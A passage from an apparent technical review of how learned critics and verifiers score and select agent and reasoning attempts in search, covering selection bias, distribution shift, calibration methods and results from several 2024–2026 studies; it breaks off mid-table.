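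The search used more computation than plain sampling. Even with one final solution, it generated eight candidates for every step, which makes its early lead less impressive. With 32 solutions, it generated 256 candidates per step and still did worse than 32 plain samples.

Yu and colleagues examined where searches failed when the outcome-trained critic kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They ran 4 continuations from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and dataset, the policy had produced viable candidates at some step and the critic had discarded them all. In the rest, the policy had produced none. This test is lenient, since a candidate with a 5% chance of success passes it 56% of the time with 16 continuations. Some of the discarded candidates were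 therefore poor prospects, although a better critic would still have kept the best of them.

When the researchers kept 8 partial solutions and only increased the number of candidates they chose from, coverage didn't improve and sometimes fell. They also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the share of problems on which the critic kept one barely rose, levelled off or fell.

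Weakening the critic's influence helped. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring candidates, the researchers sampled at random with a preference for high scores, using a temperature setting to control the strength of that preference. At temperature 10, the search kept a viable candidate more often than with strict ranking, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 in both held-out settings. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate was at most 11% more likely to be picked than the worst at this temperature, so the selection was close to random. Completing each partial solution once and having the critic score the finished version also helped, but by no more than 6 points. The researchers measured these gains at the selection step and didn't test whether the changes improved final coverage.

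A random choice can beat the ranking here partly because coverage requires only one of the kept candidates to be correct. The eight highest-scoring candidates may all follow the same idea, and they all fail if it is wrong. This can happen even with a calibrated critic. Suppose there are two approaches to a problem, and the critic correctly gives one a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. Keeping only continuations of the first gives a coverage of 60%, while keeping one of each gives 100%. The gap between critic-guided search and repeated sampling therefore reflects both the critic's mistakes and a loss of variety, and the study doesn't separate the two.

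Coverage also counts a problem as solved when any of 32 solutions is right, even if no one can tell which. Yu and colleagues point out that this is the right measure when something, such as a proof checker, can identify the correct solution. Otherwise, repeated sampling still needs a critic to pick the final answer, and that choice is subject to the same selection bias. When Cinquin and colleagues required a single answer from each method, beam search did about as well as best-of-8.

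### The search rule can also be at fault

A fall in accuracy at large search budgets doesn't prove that the critic caused it. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo tree search with a fine-tuned Llama2-7B and a trained value network as the critic. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% with a medium budget to 53.6% with a large one. On Game24, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, it fell from 84.3% to 82.9%.

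ReSCALE changes how the search divides its budget without changing the policy or critic. It gives each candidate action the same number of simulations, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats this until one action is left. With 8 actions and 24 simulations, each action gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third. Accuracy now rose with the budget, reaching 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing this elimination procedure lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

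The researchers found that the original search spent most of its simulations on a few actions and then chose the most visited one, so an action with a lucky early score could keep attracting visits while better ones went untested. Dividing each round's simulations equally among the surviving actions provides more evidence about each one before the next cut. This reduces the influence of random errors but can't correct mistakes that the critic makes every time.

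### Agents that act in an environment

The studies by Dalal, Yu, Ugadiarov and their colleagues concern reasoning problems, but some agent experiments show the same decline. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) tested ways to choose among several attempts on BFCL V3, a benchmark of calls to software functions, and on SWE-bench Verified. On BFCL V3, selection by a language model worked fairly well with two candidates but got worse with larger pools. A method based on the agent's own confidence was the most stable, reaching 76.7% with 16 candidates on BFCL V3 and 45.2% with 8 on SWE-bench Verified. Shum and colleagues found that more attempts could lower a software agent's success rate when its critic was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples.

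In a milder and more common pattern, selection doesn't keep up with the supply of correct attempts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, called coverage, rose steadily as agents made more attempts, but every method of choosing one lagged behind. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), using a learned critic to choose among more attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, but the rate remained below coverage. A growing gap isn't by itself evidence of selection bias, since any imperfect critic will miss some correct attempts.

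A better critic can pick successful attempts more often from the same pool. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used Scout, a 4-billion-parameter critic trained on annotated failures, to choose among agents' attempts at command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scout's choices succeeded on 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash choosing from the same pool. The differences were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where Scout reached 78.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.8% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 77.4%. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared two ways of using the same model as a critic, with five attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. One picked a successful attempt on 74 tasks and the other on 80. Neither paper's comparison varied the size of the pool, so these results don't rule out a decline with many more attempts.

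*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) directly estimates the optimizer's curse, though for choosing between versions of an agent's instructions rather than branches of a search. The version that scored best on the training tasks scored 0.20 lower on the test tasks. The paper attributes 0.09 of this drop to a difference between the two sets of tasks that affected every version, and 0.11 to having picked the top scorer. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.11 runs from −0.08 to 0.33, so the experiment can't establish that picking the top scorer contributed to the drop.

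## Do critic scores predict success on unfamiliar tasks?

A critic learns from one set of attempts and then scores another. The tasks may be new, a different agent may be making the attempts, or a search may have steered them to states that ordinary attempts never reach. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Five kinds matter for a tree search:

| What is unfamiliar | Example |
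|---|---|
| A new task from a known benchmark | The critic learned from 100 requests to an airline's help desk and now scores attempts at another one |
| A harder task | The critic learned from school problems and now scores attempts at competition problems |
| A new domain | The critic learned from customer service and now scores medical diagnosis |
| A new policy | The requests are the same, but another language model handles them |
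| States that only a search reaches | The agent keeps revising a step until the critic gives it a high score |

A new policy changes the correct score, because the success probability depends on which agent continues the attempt. With the other kinds of shift, the correct score for a given state and policy stays the same, but the critic has to estimate it for states unlike those in its training data. Real applications often combine several kinds of shift, as do most experiments.

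A shift can ruin calibration without affecting the ranking. Suppose $e$ is the evidence that a critic finds in an attempt, such as an error message or a confirmed order. Bayes' rule gives the odds of success:

$$\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid e)}{\Pr(y=0\mid e)}=\frac{\Pr(e\mid y=1)}{\Pr(e\mid y=0)}\times\frac{\Pr(y=1)}{\Pr(y=0)}.$$

If the agent succeeds on 80% of the training tasks, the last fraction is 4. Evidence that is twice as common in successes as in failures then gives odds of 8 to 1, or a score of 0.89. On a harder benchmark where the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the same evidence gives odds of 2 to 9, or a score of 0.18. A critic that still outputs 0.89 is badly miscalibrated. But the correct odds fall by a factor of 36 for every attempt, so the attempts stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

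This holds only if the share of successes that show the evidence is the same on both benchmarks, and so is the share of failures that show it. If long attempts usually fail on one benchmark and usually succeed on the other, the ranking also gets worse.

### New tasks from a known benchmark

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to act as its own critic. With every action, the agent outputs its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the current attempt will succeed. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

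Training used reinforcement learning with six attempts at each task. The agent earned $1-(c-Y)^2$ for its confidence, where $c$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $Y$ is the eventual outcome. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is $1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c=p$. Hathidara compared four variants of this reward with a control that rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format. The test used 128 new ALFWorld tasks:

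| Measure | Untrained | Format reward only | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

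Calibration improved greatly on new tasks, but much of this came from learning the average success rate. Only 4.6% to 5.7% of steps, depending on the agent, belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163 after training. Constant predictions at those success rates would have Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful attempts, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant prediction.

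The pooled AUROC over all steps is also misleading because failed attempts tend to run longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. A rule that scores each step only by how early it comes had an AUROC of 0.817 on the untrained agent's attempts, while the trained agents' confidence reached only 0.742 to 0.799 on their own attempts. On the first three steps, this rule performs at chance, so the AUROC figures in the table use only those steps.

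Before running the experiment, Hathidara chose within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main measure. None of the four variants met the criterion for success. Their AUROCs were 0.026 to 0.092 lower than the untrained agent's, and every interval for the difference included zero. Each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, because it required tasks on which both agents had succeeded at least once and failed at least once. A modest gain is still possible, but these results show no sign of one.

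The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail. At the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. Hathidara traces this to the training data. When all six attempts at a task fail, nothing distinguishes one attempt from another, so training lowers the agent's confidence on that task. An agent trained this way could decide sooner to hand a task to a person, but it would be no better at choosing between branches.

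Results from two other environments are more mixed. Hathidara retrained the agent in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, so this test also uses new tasks in a known environment. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, within-task AUROC rose by 0.070 over the first three steps, with an interval above zero. But across all usable tasks, the trained agent reached only 0.506, about chance, and the format-only control reached 0.517.

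On recorded attempts at WebShop tasks, training raised the pooled AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.462 to 0.850. Step number and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.799, but the trained confidence still reached 0.811 after Hathidara statistically removed their influence. The adjusted result is better evidence that the agent learned something about its chances of success, although it rests on 18 to 23 successes. Because each task has only one recorded attempt, the data can't show whether the agent learned to judge tasks or attempts.

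### A critic with labelled examples of the same task

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports much higher within-task discrimination on new tasks with Precog-RM, a critic that first receives a few labelled attempts at the same task. Precog-RM scores an attempt in four steps.

1. A fixed text-embedding model converts each action and each observation into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning.
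2. A small transformer, the part that Gill and colleagues train, turns the whole sequence into a single point $z$ in a 128-dimensional space.
3. The program does the same for the labelled attempts, then averages the points of the successes to get $c_+$ and those of the failures to get $c_-$.
4. The score depends on which average is closer, where $d$ is distance:

$$\hat p=\frac{e^{-d(z,\,c_+)}}{e^{-d(z,\,c_+)}+e^{-d(z,\,c_-)}}.$$

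An attempt at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures scores 0.73. During training, the transformer is given four successes and four failures at one task each time and classifies other attempts at that task. It therefore learns how to compare attempts and needs no further training for a new task.

The experiments covered three benchmarks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, BFCLv3 tests calls to software functions over several turns, and AgentClinic has the agent interview a simulated patient, order tests and give a diagnosis. Three policies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini) each made 50 attempts at every task that passed an initial screening. Gill and colleagues held out a third of the tasks and tested only those on which a policy had at least five successes and five failures. This left 28 to 41 tasks per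 policy on τ²-Bench, 20 to 50 on BFCLv3 and 13 or 14 on AgentClinic.

The table gives within-task AUROC for finished attempts. The figures in brackets are for the best of three simpler classifiers, which learned each task from the same labelled attempts:

| Labelled attempts | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.871 (0.751) | 0.840 (0.729) | 0.713 (0.651) |
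| 2 of each | 0.903 (0.795) | 0.856 (0.773) | 0.763 (0.702) |
| 4 of each | 0.918 (0.839) | 0.876 (0.811) | 0.784 (0.728) |
| 8 of each | 0.926 (0.874) | 0.885 (0.852) | 0.805 (0.765) |

These are strong results for new tasks, and differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain them because every comparison stays within one task. But the method is hard to use in search because it needs labelled attempts at the same task. An agent facing a task for the first time has none, and one that already knows of a successful attempt can usually submit it. The method suits reinforcement learning better because training repeats the same tasks many times and records every outcome.

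The lower figures for AgentClinic partly reflect randomness in the policies. Gill and colleagues took finished interviews and had the policy generate the final diagnosis ten times for each. Depending on the policy, 17% to 34% of the interviews led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. Even a critic that scored each interview with the exact chance of a right diagnosis could reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. For the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, which nearly always repeated its diagnosis, the limit was 0.99.

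A second version of the critic scores unfinished attempts, which is closer to what a tree search needs. It stops an attempt as soon as the predicted chance of either success or failure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of attempts on τ²-Bench and 37% on BFCLv3, and its predictions were right 84% and 90% of the time, respectively. With a threshold of 0.8, they were right 74% and 77% of the time.

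All of these predictions had confidence above the threshold, so a critic with accurate probabilities at each step would have been right more often than that. Precog-RM was therefore overconfident on new tasks, even though it ranked finished attempts well. On AgentClinic, its early predictions were about as accurate as chance at every threshold, but it made fewer of them.

### Harder problems

Yu and colleagues couldn't isolate the critic in their tests on held-out difficulty levels. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) kept the policy fixed and changed only the problems. Its evidence comes from mathematics and science questions, not agents acting in an environment.

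They compared two kinds of critic. A discriminative critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number immediately. A generative critic first writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. Both learned to predict how often one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, would succeed on problems from a training set called DeepScaleR. Shan and colleagues then measured the mean squared error between the critics' scores and the success rates of several continuations from each partial solution:

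| Test problems | Difference from training | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 | Easier | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | Harder | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA | Science instead of mathematics | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic was more accurate on every set, and its relative advantage was larger on the three unfamiliar ones. Shan and colleagues conclude that it relies more on patterns that carry over to new problems.

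The errors in the table are lowest on AIME 2024, but this doesn't show that either critic was more accurate on competition problems than on its own training distribution. The policy probably fails at most of the AIME problems, since it solved only 30% of them even after reinforcement learning. A critic that scored nearly every partial solution close to zero would then have a small error, even if it couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones. Comparing errors across problem sets would require a baseline for each set, such as the error of the best constant prediction.

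The absolute gap between the critics also doesn't grow steadily with the shift. It is 0.014 on DeepScaleR, 0.052 on MATH500 and 0.028 on both AIME 2024 and GPQA. The generative critic's prompt states the policy's average success rate, which may also affect the gap. If Shan and colleagues updated this figure for each test set, the generative critic had direct help in adjusting to a change in the base rate, which the discriminative critic lacked.

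A separate test measured ranking. The critics scored several possible next steps for the same problem, and the researchers checked how often the highest score went to the step with the best success rate in rollouts:

| Candidates | Random choice | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

A tree search makes this kind of choice, and the generative critic was better at it. It still failed to pick the best of eight steps two-thirds of the time, though some of the steps it picked may have been nearly as good. The test doesn't vary the kind of problem, so it doesn't show whether the ranking advantage also holds on harder problems.

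In these experiments, making a discriminative critic larger did not make up for its lack of written reasoning. Its error on familiar problems hardly changed between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, while the generative critic's error fell steadily. The generative critic is slower, however. Reinforcement learning with it took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as with the discriminative critic, and a tree search would have to generate written reasoning for every state it scores.

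### New policies

To test whether a critic can judge an unfamiliar agent, Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on attempts by one, two or all three policies. All the tests used held-out tasks, so the critic faced new tasks and, in the first two columns, a new policy as well. It received four labelled successes and four labelled failures by the policy it had to judge. The figures are within-task AUROC, averaged over the three benchmarks:

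| Policy being scored | Trained on one other policy | Trained on both other policies | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768, 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814, 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763, 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.863 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.865 |

Training the critic on two policies instead of one closed more than half of the gap to a critic that had also trained on the policy being tested. This is good evidence that critics can learn something general about success in a domain, and that training on several policies helps.

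Much of the critic's performance comes from the labelled attempts, however. Gill and colleagues also tested an untrained version of the critic, in which the transformer had random weights. It still compared each attempt with the labelled ones and reached an average AUROC of about 0.77 across the three benchmarks. Training on all three policies added about 0.09, compared with about 0.02 for training on one other policy and about 0.06 for training on two others. By this measure, about a quarter of the benefit of training transferred from a single policy and about two-thirds from two.

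Gill and colleagues attribute the gain from a second policy to more varied behaviour, since all the policies attempted the same tasks. But a second policy could also add usable tasks, because a task entered the training data only if the policy had at least eight successes and eight failures on it. On BFCLv3, 93 tasks met this condition for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 36 for GPT-5-mini.

They also applied the critic to a fourth policy, Qwen3-8B, while reinforcement learning was changing it. The domain was familiar, τ²-Bench's online shop, but most of the labelled attempts at first came from the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. When the critic's confidence in success or failure passed a threshold, the program stopped the attempt and used the predicted outcome as its reward. Before training, the policy solved 20.8% of the test tasks:

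| Training method | Computation saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts run to the end | – | 35.0% |
| Early stopping, threshold 0.8 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Early stopping, threshold 0.7 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The predictions were accurate enough to preserve 78% of the improvement with the higher threshold, but only 53% with the lower one. These are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of more than 3 points, so the smaller loss may be partly chance. A more cautious setting, which collected labels only from the current run and let a quarter of the attempts finish regardless, used 10.1% less computation with no measurable loss.

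Zainullina and colleagues trained a critic for software agents that also helped GPT-4o, even though it hadn't been trained on that model's attempts. This is evidence of transfer without labelled examples. Their test measured the result of selecting actions with the critic, not its calibration, so the critic may have ranked GPT-4o's actions well even if its scores were poor estimates of how often they would succeed.

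A critic needs information about a new policy to be calibrated for it. Shan and colleagues found that GPT-5, used as a critic without special training, had a mean squared error of 0.164 when judging the Qwen model's partial solutions. Telling it the model's size and average success rate reduced the error to 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the Qwen model's outcomes reached 0.051 with the same description and 0.058 without it. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the small critic, but it had no direct data on how often the Qwen model recovers from a mistake.

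### New domains

Precog-RM did much worse when the benchmark itself was new. Gill and colleagues trained it on attempts by all three policies from one, two or three benchmarks, then measured within-task AUROC on held-out tasks. As before, it received labelled attempts at each test task:

| Training data | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
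| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| One other benchmark | 0.763, 0.796 | 0.745, 0.777 | 0.619, 0.617 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

Every critic that had trained only on other benchmarks did worse than the untrained one. Gill and colleagues explain that training adapts the critic's representations to the differences that matter in the training domains, which removes information that a random transformer would have kept. For example, a critic trained on help-desk conversations might learn to ignore details that determine a diagnosis.

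A single critic trained on all three benchmarks could still serve them almost as well as three specialists, which makes it a practical solution for a developer with a known set of applications. The experiment can't show whether training on dozens of domains would produce a critic that handles new ones, because no critic was trained on more than two domains before being tested on an unfamiliar one.

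In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach that transferred better in some cases. Their calibrator ignores what the agent writes and summarises its token probabilities in 48 features, which fall into four groups:

- how the model's confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
- how high it is in the first and last steps
- how many steps and tokens the attempt contains.

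A logistic regression then predicts success by converting a weighted sum of the features to a number between 0 and 1. It has only 48 weights and a constant to learn, so a few hundred attempts can be enough to train it. One version uses all the features, and a reduced version drops those that contribute little. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the logistic regression was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on 100 to 400 attempts.

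Zhang and colleagues trained the calibrator on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to others. The results below are for the reduced version. They measure calibration and pooled discrimination for finished attempts by tool-using agents, and "direct" refers to a calibrator trained on the test benchmark itself:

| Trained on → tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct |
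|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Calibrators transferred between sets of factual questions worked about as well as those trained directly on the target set. Transfer from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, worked about as well too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the short answer format matters as much as the subject. On small datasets, a calibrator trained on another dataset can do slightly better than one trained directly, perhaps because it learned from more or cleaner examples.

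In the last row, the transferred calibrator ranked attempts on HLE, the very hard exam, as well as the direct one did, but its scores were wrong by 0.50 on average. A change in the base rate would produce this pattern. The direct calibrator's Brier score of 0.090 suggests that the agents succeeded on only about 10% of HLE questions, so a calibrator trained on tasks with higher success rates would give scores that are far too high. The base rate can't fully explain the failure on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because AUROC fell there too.

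The hardest test was GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require planning, web searches and other tools. Zhang and colleagues trained a general calibrator on seven other benchmarks and applied it to GAIA without further training:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability in the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Trained on factual questions only | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
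| Trained on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| Trained on seven other benchmarks, all features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| Trained on seven other benchmarks, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

Training on more varied data cut the ECE by more than half, and the general calibrator was better calibrated than the one trained on GAIA itself. Unlike Precog-RM, the general calibrator needed no labelled attempts from the new benchmark. This improvement is useful for a system that reports its confidence to a user.

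The general calibrator's ability to separate successes from failures improved much less. Its Brier score was 0.245 to 0.250, while a critic that gave every attempt a score of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes. AUROC stayed between 0.607 and 0.686 for every method in the table. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked, so errors in the outcome labels may lower these figures a little.

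An AUROC of 0.647 would help a search only slightly, even if this pooled figure held within each task. Suppose an agent makes two independent attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance of success. Both succeed a quarter of the time, and exactly one succeeds half the time. A critic that picks the successful attempt in 64.7% of the cases where only one succeeds raises the success rate from 50% to 57%, while a perfect critic would raise it to 75%.

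In a tree search, the calibrator would face a further difficulty that these tests didn't cover. Sibling branches differ only in their last step, so only features affected by that step could separate them, and the calibrator learned the weights of those features from finished attempts.

### States that only the search reaches

A tree search produces new kinds of attempts by following the critic's scores, and the critic must then score those attempts too. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifier reads a chain of reasoning and either accepts it or points to the first faulty step, but it doesn't estimate a success probability. The paper includes no experiments with agents.

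In the basic version, the verifier learns from solutions drawn at random from a distribution $D$, each labelled with its first mistake. The learner considers a finite set $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any that makes no errors on the training examples. A verifier that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of solutions would pass $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding up this risk over all the verifiers in $H$ shows that

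$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million possible verifiers, 369 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

This guarantee covers only new solutions drawn from the same distribution $D$. A verifier with a 5% error rate could still be wrong every time on a type of solution that makes up 4% of $D$, or on any type that never occurs in $D$. Ordinary use would rarely expose such a weakness, but an agent that keeps revising its work until the verifier accepts it may well do so.

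Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback can cause the distribution shift. If the verifier rejects step 5, the agent replaces that step. The revised solution no longer comes from $D$, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, and each further try gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. A search that discards low-scoring branches and extends high-scoring ones has the same effect. Chen and colleagues' results with iterative correction are an example.

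A stronger guarantee is possible with what Balcan and colleagues call a "trustable" verifier. On most new problems, such a verifier accepts the correct solutions and rejects every faulty one, no matter how the agent arrived at it. The problems must still come from the training distribution, so the guarantee covers states that a search reaches but not a new domain.

Training such a verifier requires every correct solution to each training problem. The learner then creates the faulty examples itself by replacing each step of a correct solution, one at a time, with every other possible step. A ten-step solution with 1,000 possible steps at each point gives 9,990 faulty examples. This method requires no more training problems than before, because the examples from each problem cover every way of departing from a correct solution.

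These requirements are hard to meet for language-model agents, whose actions can be any text and whose tasks often have many solutions. If the training data includes only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of possible verifiers rather than to its logarithm. For a million possible verifiers, that means about a million examples or more instead of a few hundred. The resulting verifier never accepts a faulty solution, but it may reject some correct ones.

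Balcan and colleagues also show that a verifier of this kind can be as hard to learn as the task itself. Suppose each problem has a single accepted solution, and the verifier rejects any step that departs from it. An agent with no skill could then try first steps until the verifier accepted one, and repeat this for each later step. With ten steps and 1,000 possibilities for each, it would find the solution in at most 10,000 tries.

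## Can a critic be recalibrated, and does the correction hold on new tasks?

A developer who knows how a critic's scores compare with actual outcomes can correct the scores. The simplest corrections convert the scores into new ones without changing the critic. They work when the critic makes the same error everywhere, but its errors often change with the task. Other methods retrain part of the critic, make it estimate its own uncertainty, or give it more information, such as records of its past judgments.

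### Converting the scores

Temperature scaling changes how extreme the scores are. A process reward model usually produces two numbers, one for "good" and one for "bad", and its score depends on their difference $\ell$. The developer divides this difference by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell/T}}.$$

If $\ell=2$, the score is 0.88 at $T=1$, 0.73 at $T=2$ and 0.62 at $T=4$. The developer picks the temperature with the lowest error on validation data with known outcomes. No temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so temperature scaling can't fully correct a critic that gives 0.9 to attempts that succeed 10% of the time.

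Isotonic regression can follow a more complicated pattern of errors. It finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the observed success rates. Suppose equal numbers of states score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and succeed 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% of the time. The success rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and assigns both their average success rate. The new scores are 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.60.

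Histogram binning divides the scale into intervals of equal width and replaces each score with the success rate of its interval. In the same example, 0.4 becomes 0.3 and 0.6 becomes 0.2, which reverses the ranking of those two groups. Both methods also give some different scores the same value, which can remove distinctions that a search needs.

All three methods convert a score using only the score itself, so none of them can be accurate for two kinds of problem when the same score corresponds to a different success rate on each. Suppose attempts scored 0.8 succeed 70% of the time on school problems and 10% of the time on competition problems. A conversion fitted to school problems turns 0.8 into 0.7, which is still 0.6 too high for competition problems. A conversion fitted to an equal mixture of the two turns 0.8 into 0.4. ECE on the mixture is then zero, but the converted score is 0.3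 too low for school problems and 0.3 too high for competition problems.

Park and colleagues compared these conversions on the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model for mathematics. The conversions often helped for weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, because the critic overestimated nearly all of their attempts. Conversions fitted to the easier problems in MATH typically failed on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

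### Retraining the critic on rollouts

Park and colleagues retrained part of the critic so that the correction could adjust the same score differently depending on the kind of question and the position of the current step.

They took 500 questions from the MATH training set and estimated success probabilities with the rollout procedure described earlier. With 20 steps per solution, this comes to 640,000 continuations. These estimates apply only to the policy that generated the continuations, so each of the six policies in the study needed its own correction.

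The researchers kept the critic's original weights and trained a small set of additional weights, so the program can compute the original and corrected scores together. It uses the original score to rank attempts and the corrected score to decide how many attempts to make.

The corrected critic gives three estimates for each state, which are the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of its success probability. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate. Among states that look alike to the critic, the true probability should fall below it only 10% of the time. To train the estimate $r$ of quantile $\beta$ against an observed success rate $\tilde p$, the researchers used the loss

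$$L_\beta(r,\tilde p)=\beta\max(0,\tilde p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-\tilde p).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, an overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an underestimate of the same size. A small increase in $r$ raises the loss at a rate of $1-\beta$ for states whose success rate is below $r$ and lowers it at a rate of $\beta$ for states above $r$. If $F$ is the share of states below $r$, the two effects balance when $(1-\beta)F=\beta(1-F)$, which gives $F=\beta$, so the best estimate is the $\beta$-quantile of the success rates.

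In the earlier group of states with a calibrated score of 0.5, half succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Basing the budget on the group's 10% quantile, which is 0.1, raises it from seven samples to 44 and gives the harder states a 99% chance of at least one success.

Noise in the labels makes the estimate more cautious than intended. If a state has a 25% chance of success, all eight continuations fail about 10% of the time. Even a critic that identified such states perfectly would learn a 10% quantile of zero for them and for all harder states. The budget formula then sets no limit on attempts, although 21 are enough for a state with a 20% chance of success.

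### Does the correction transfer to harder problems?

For R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the critic's ECE on MATH500 fell from 0.11 to 0.09. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it fell from 0.51 to 0.07, although the correction used only MATH questions. These figures use the 50% quantile as the score. Park and colleagues cite the AIME improvement as evidence that the method works on unfamiliar data.

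But these policies rarely solve AIME problems, so a critic that always output zero would also have a low ECE, equal to the average success rate. The table gives the results for all six policies. Its last column shows a variant of ECE that gives every bin equal weight, however few states the bin contains:

| Policy | AIME problems solved per attempt | ECE before | ECE after | Equal-weight error after |
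|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.399 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.283 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.157 |
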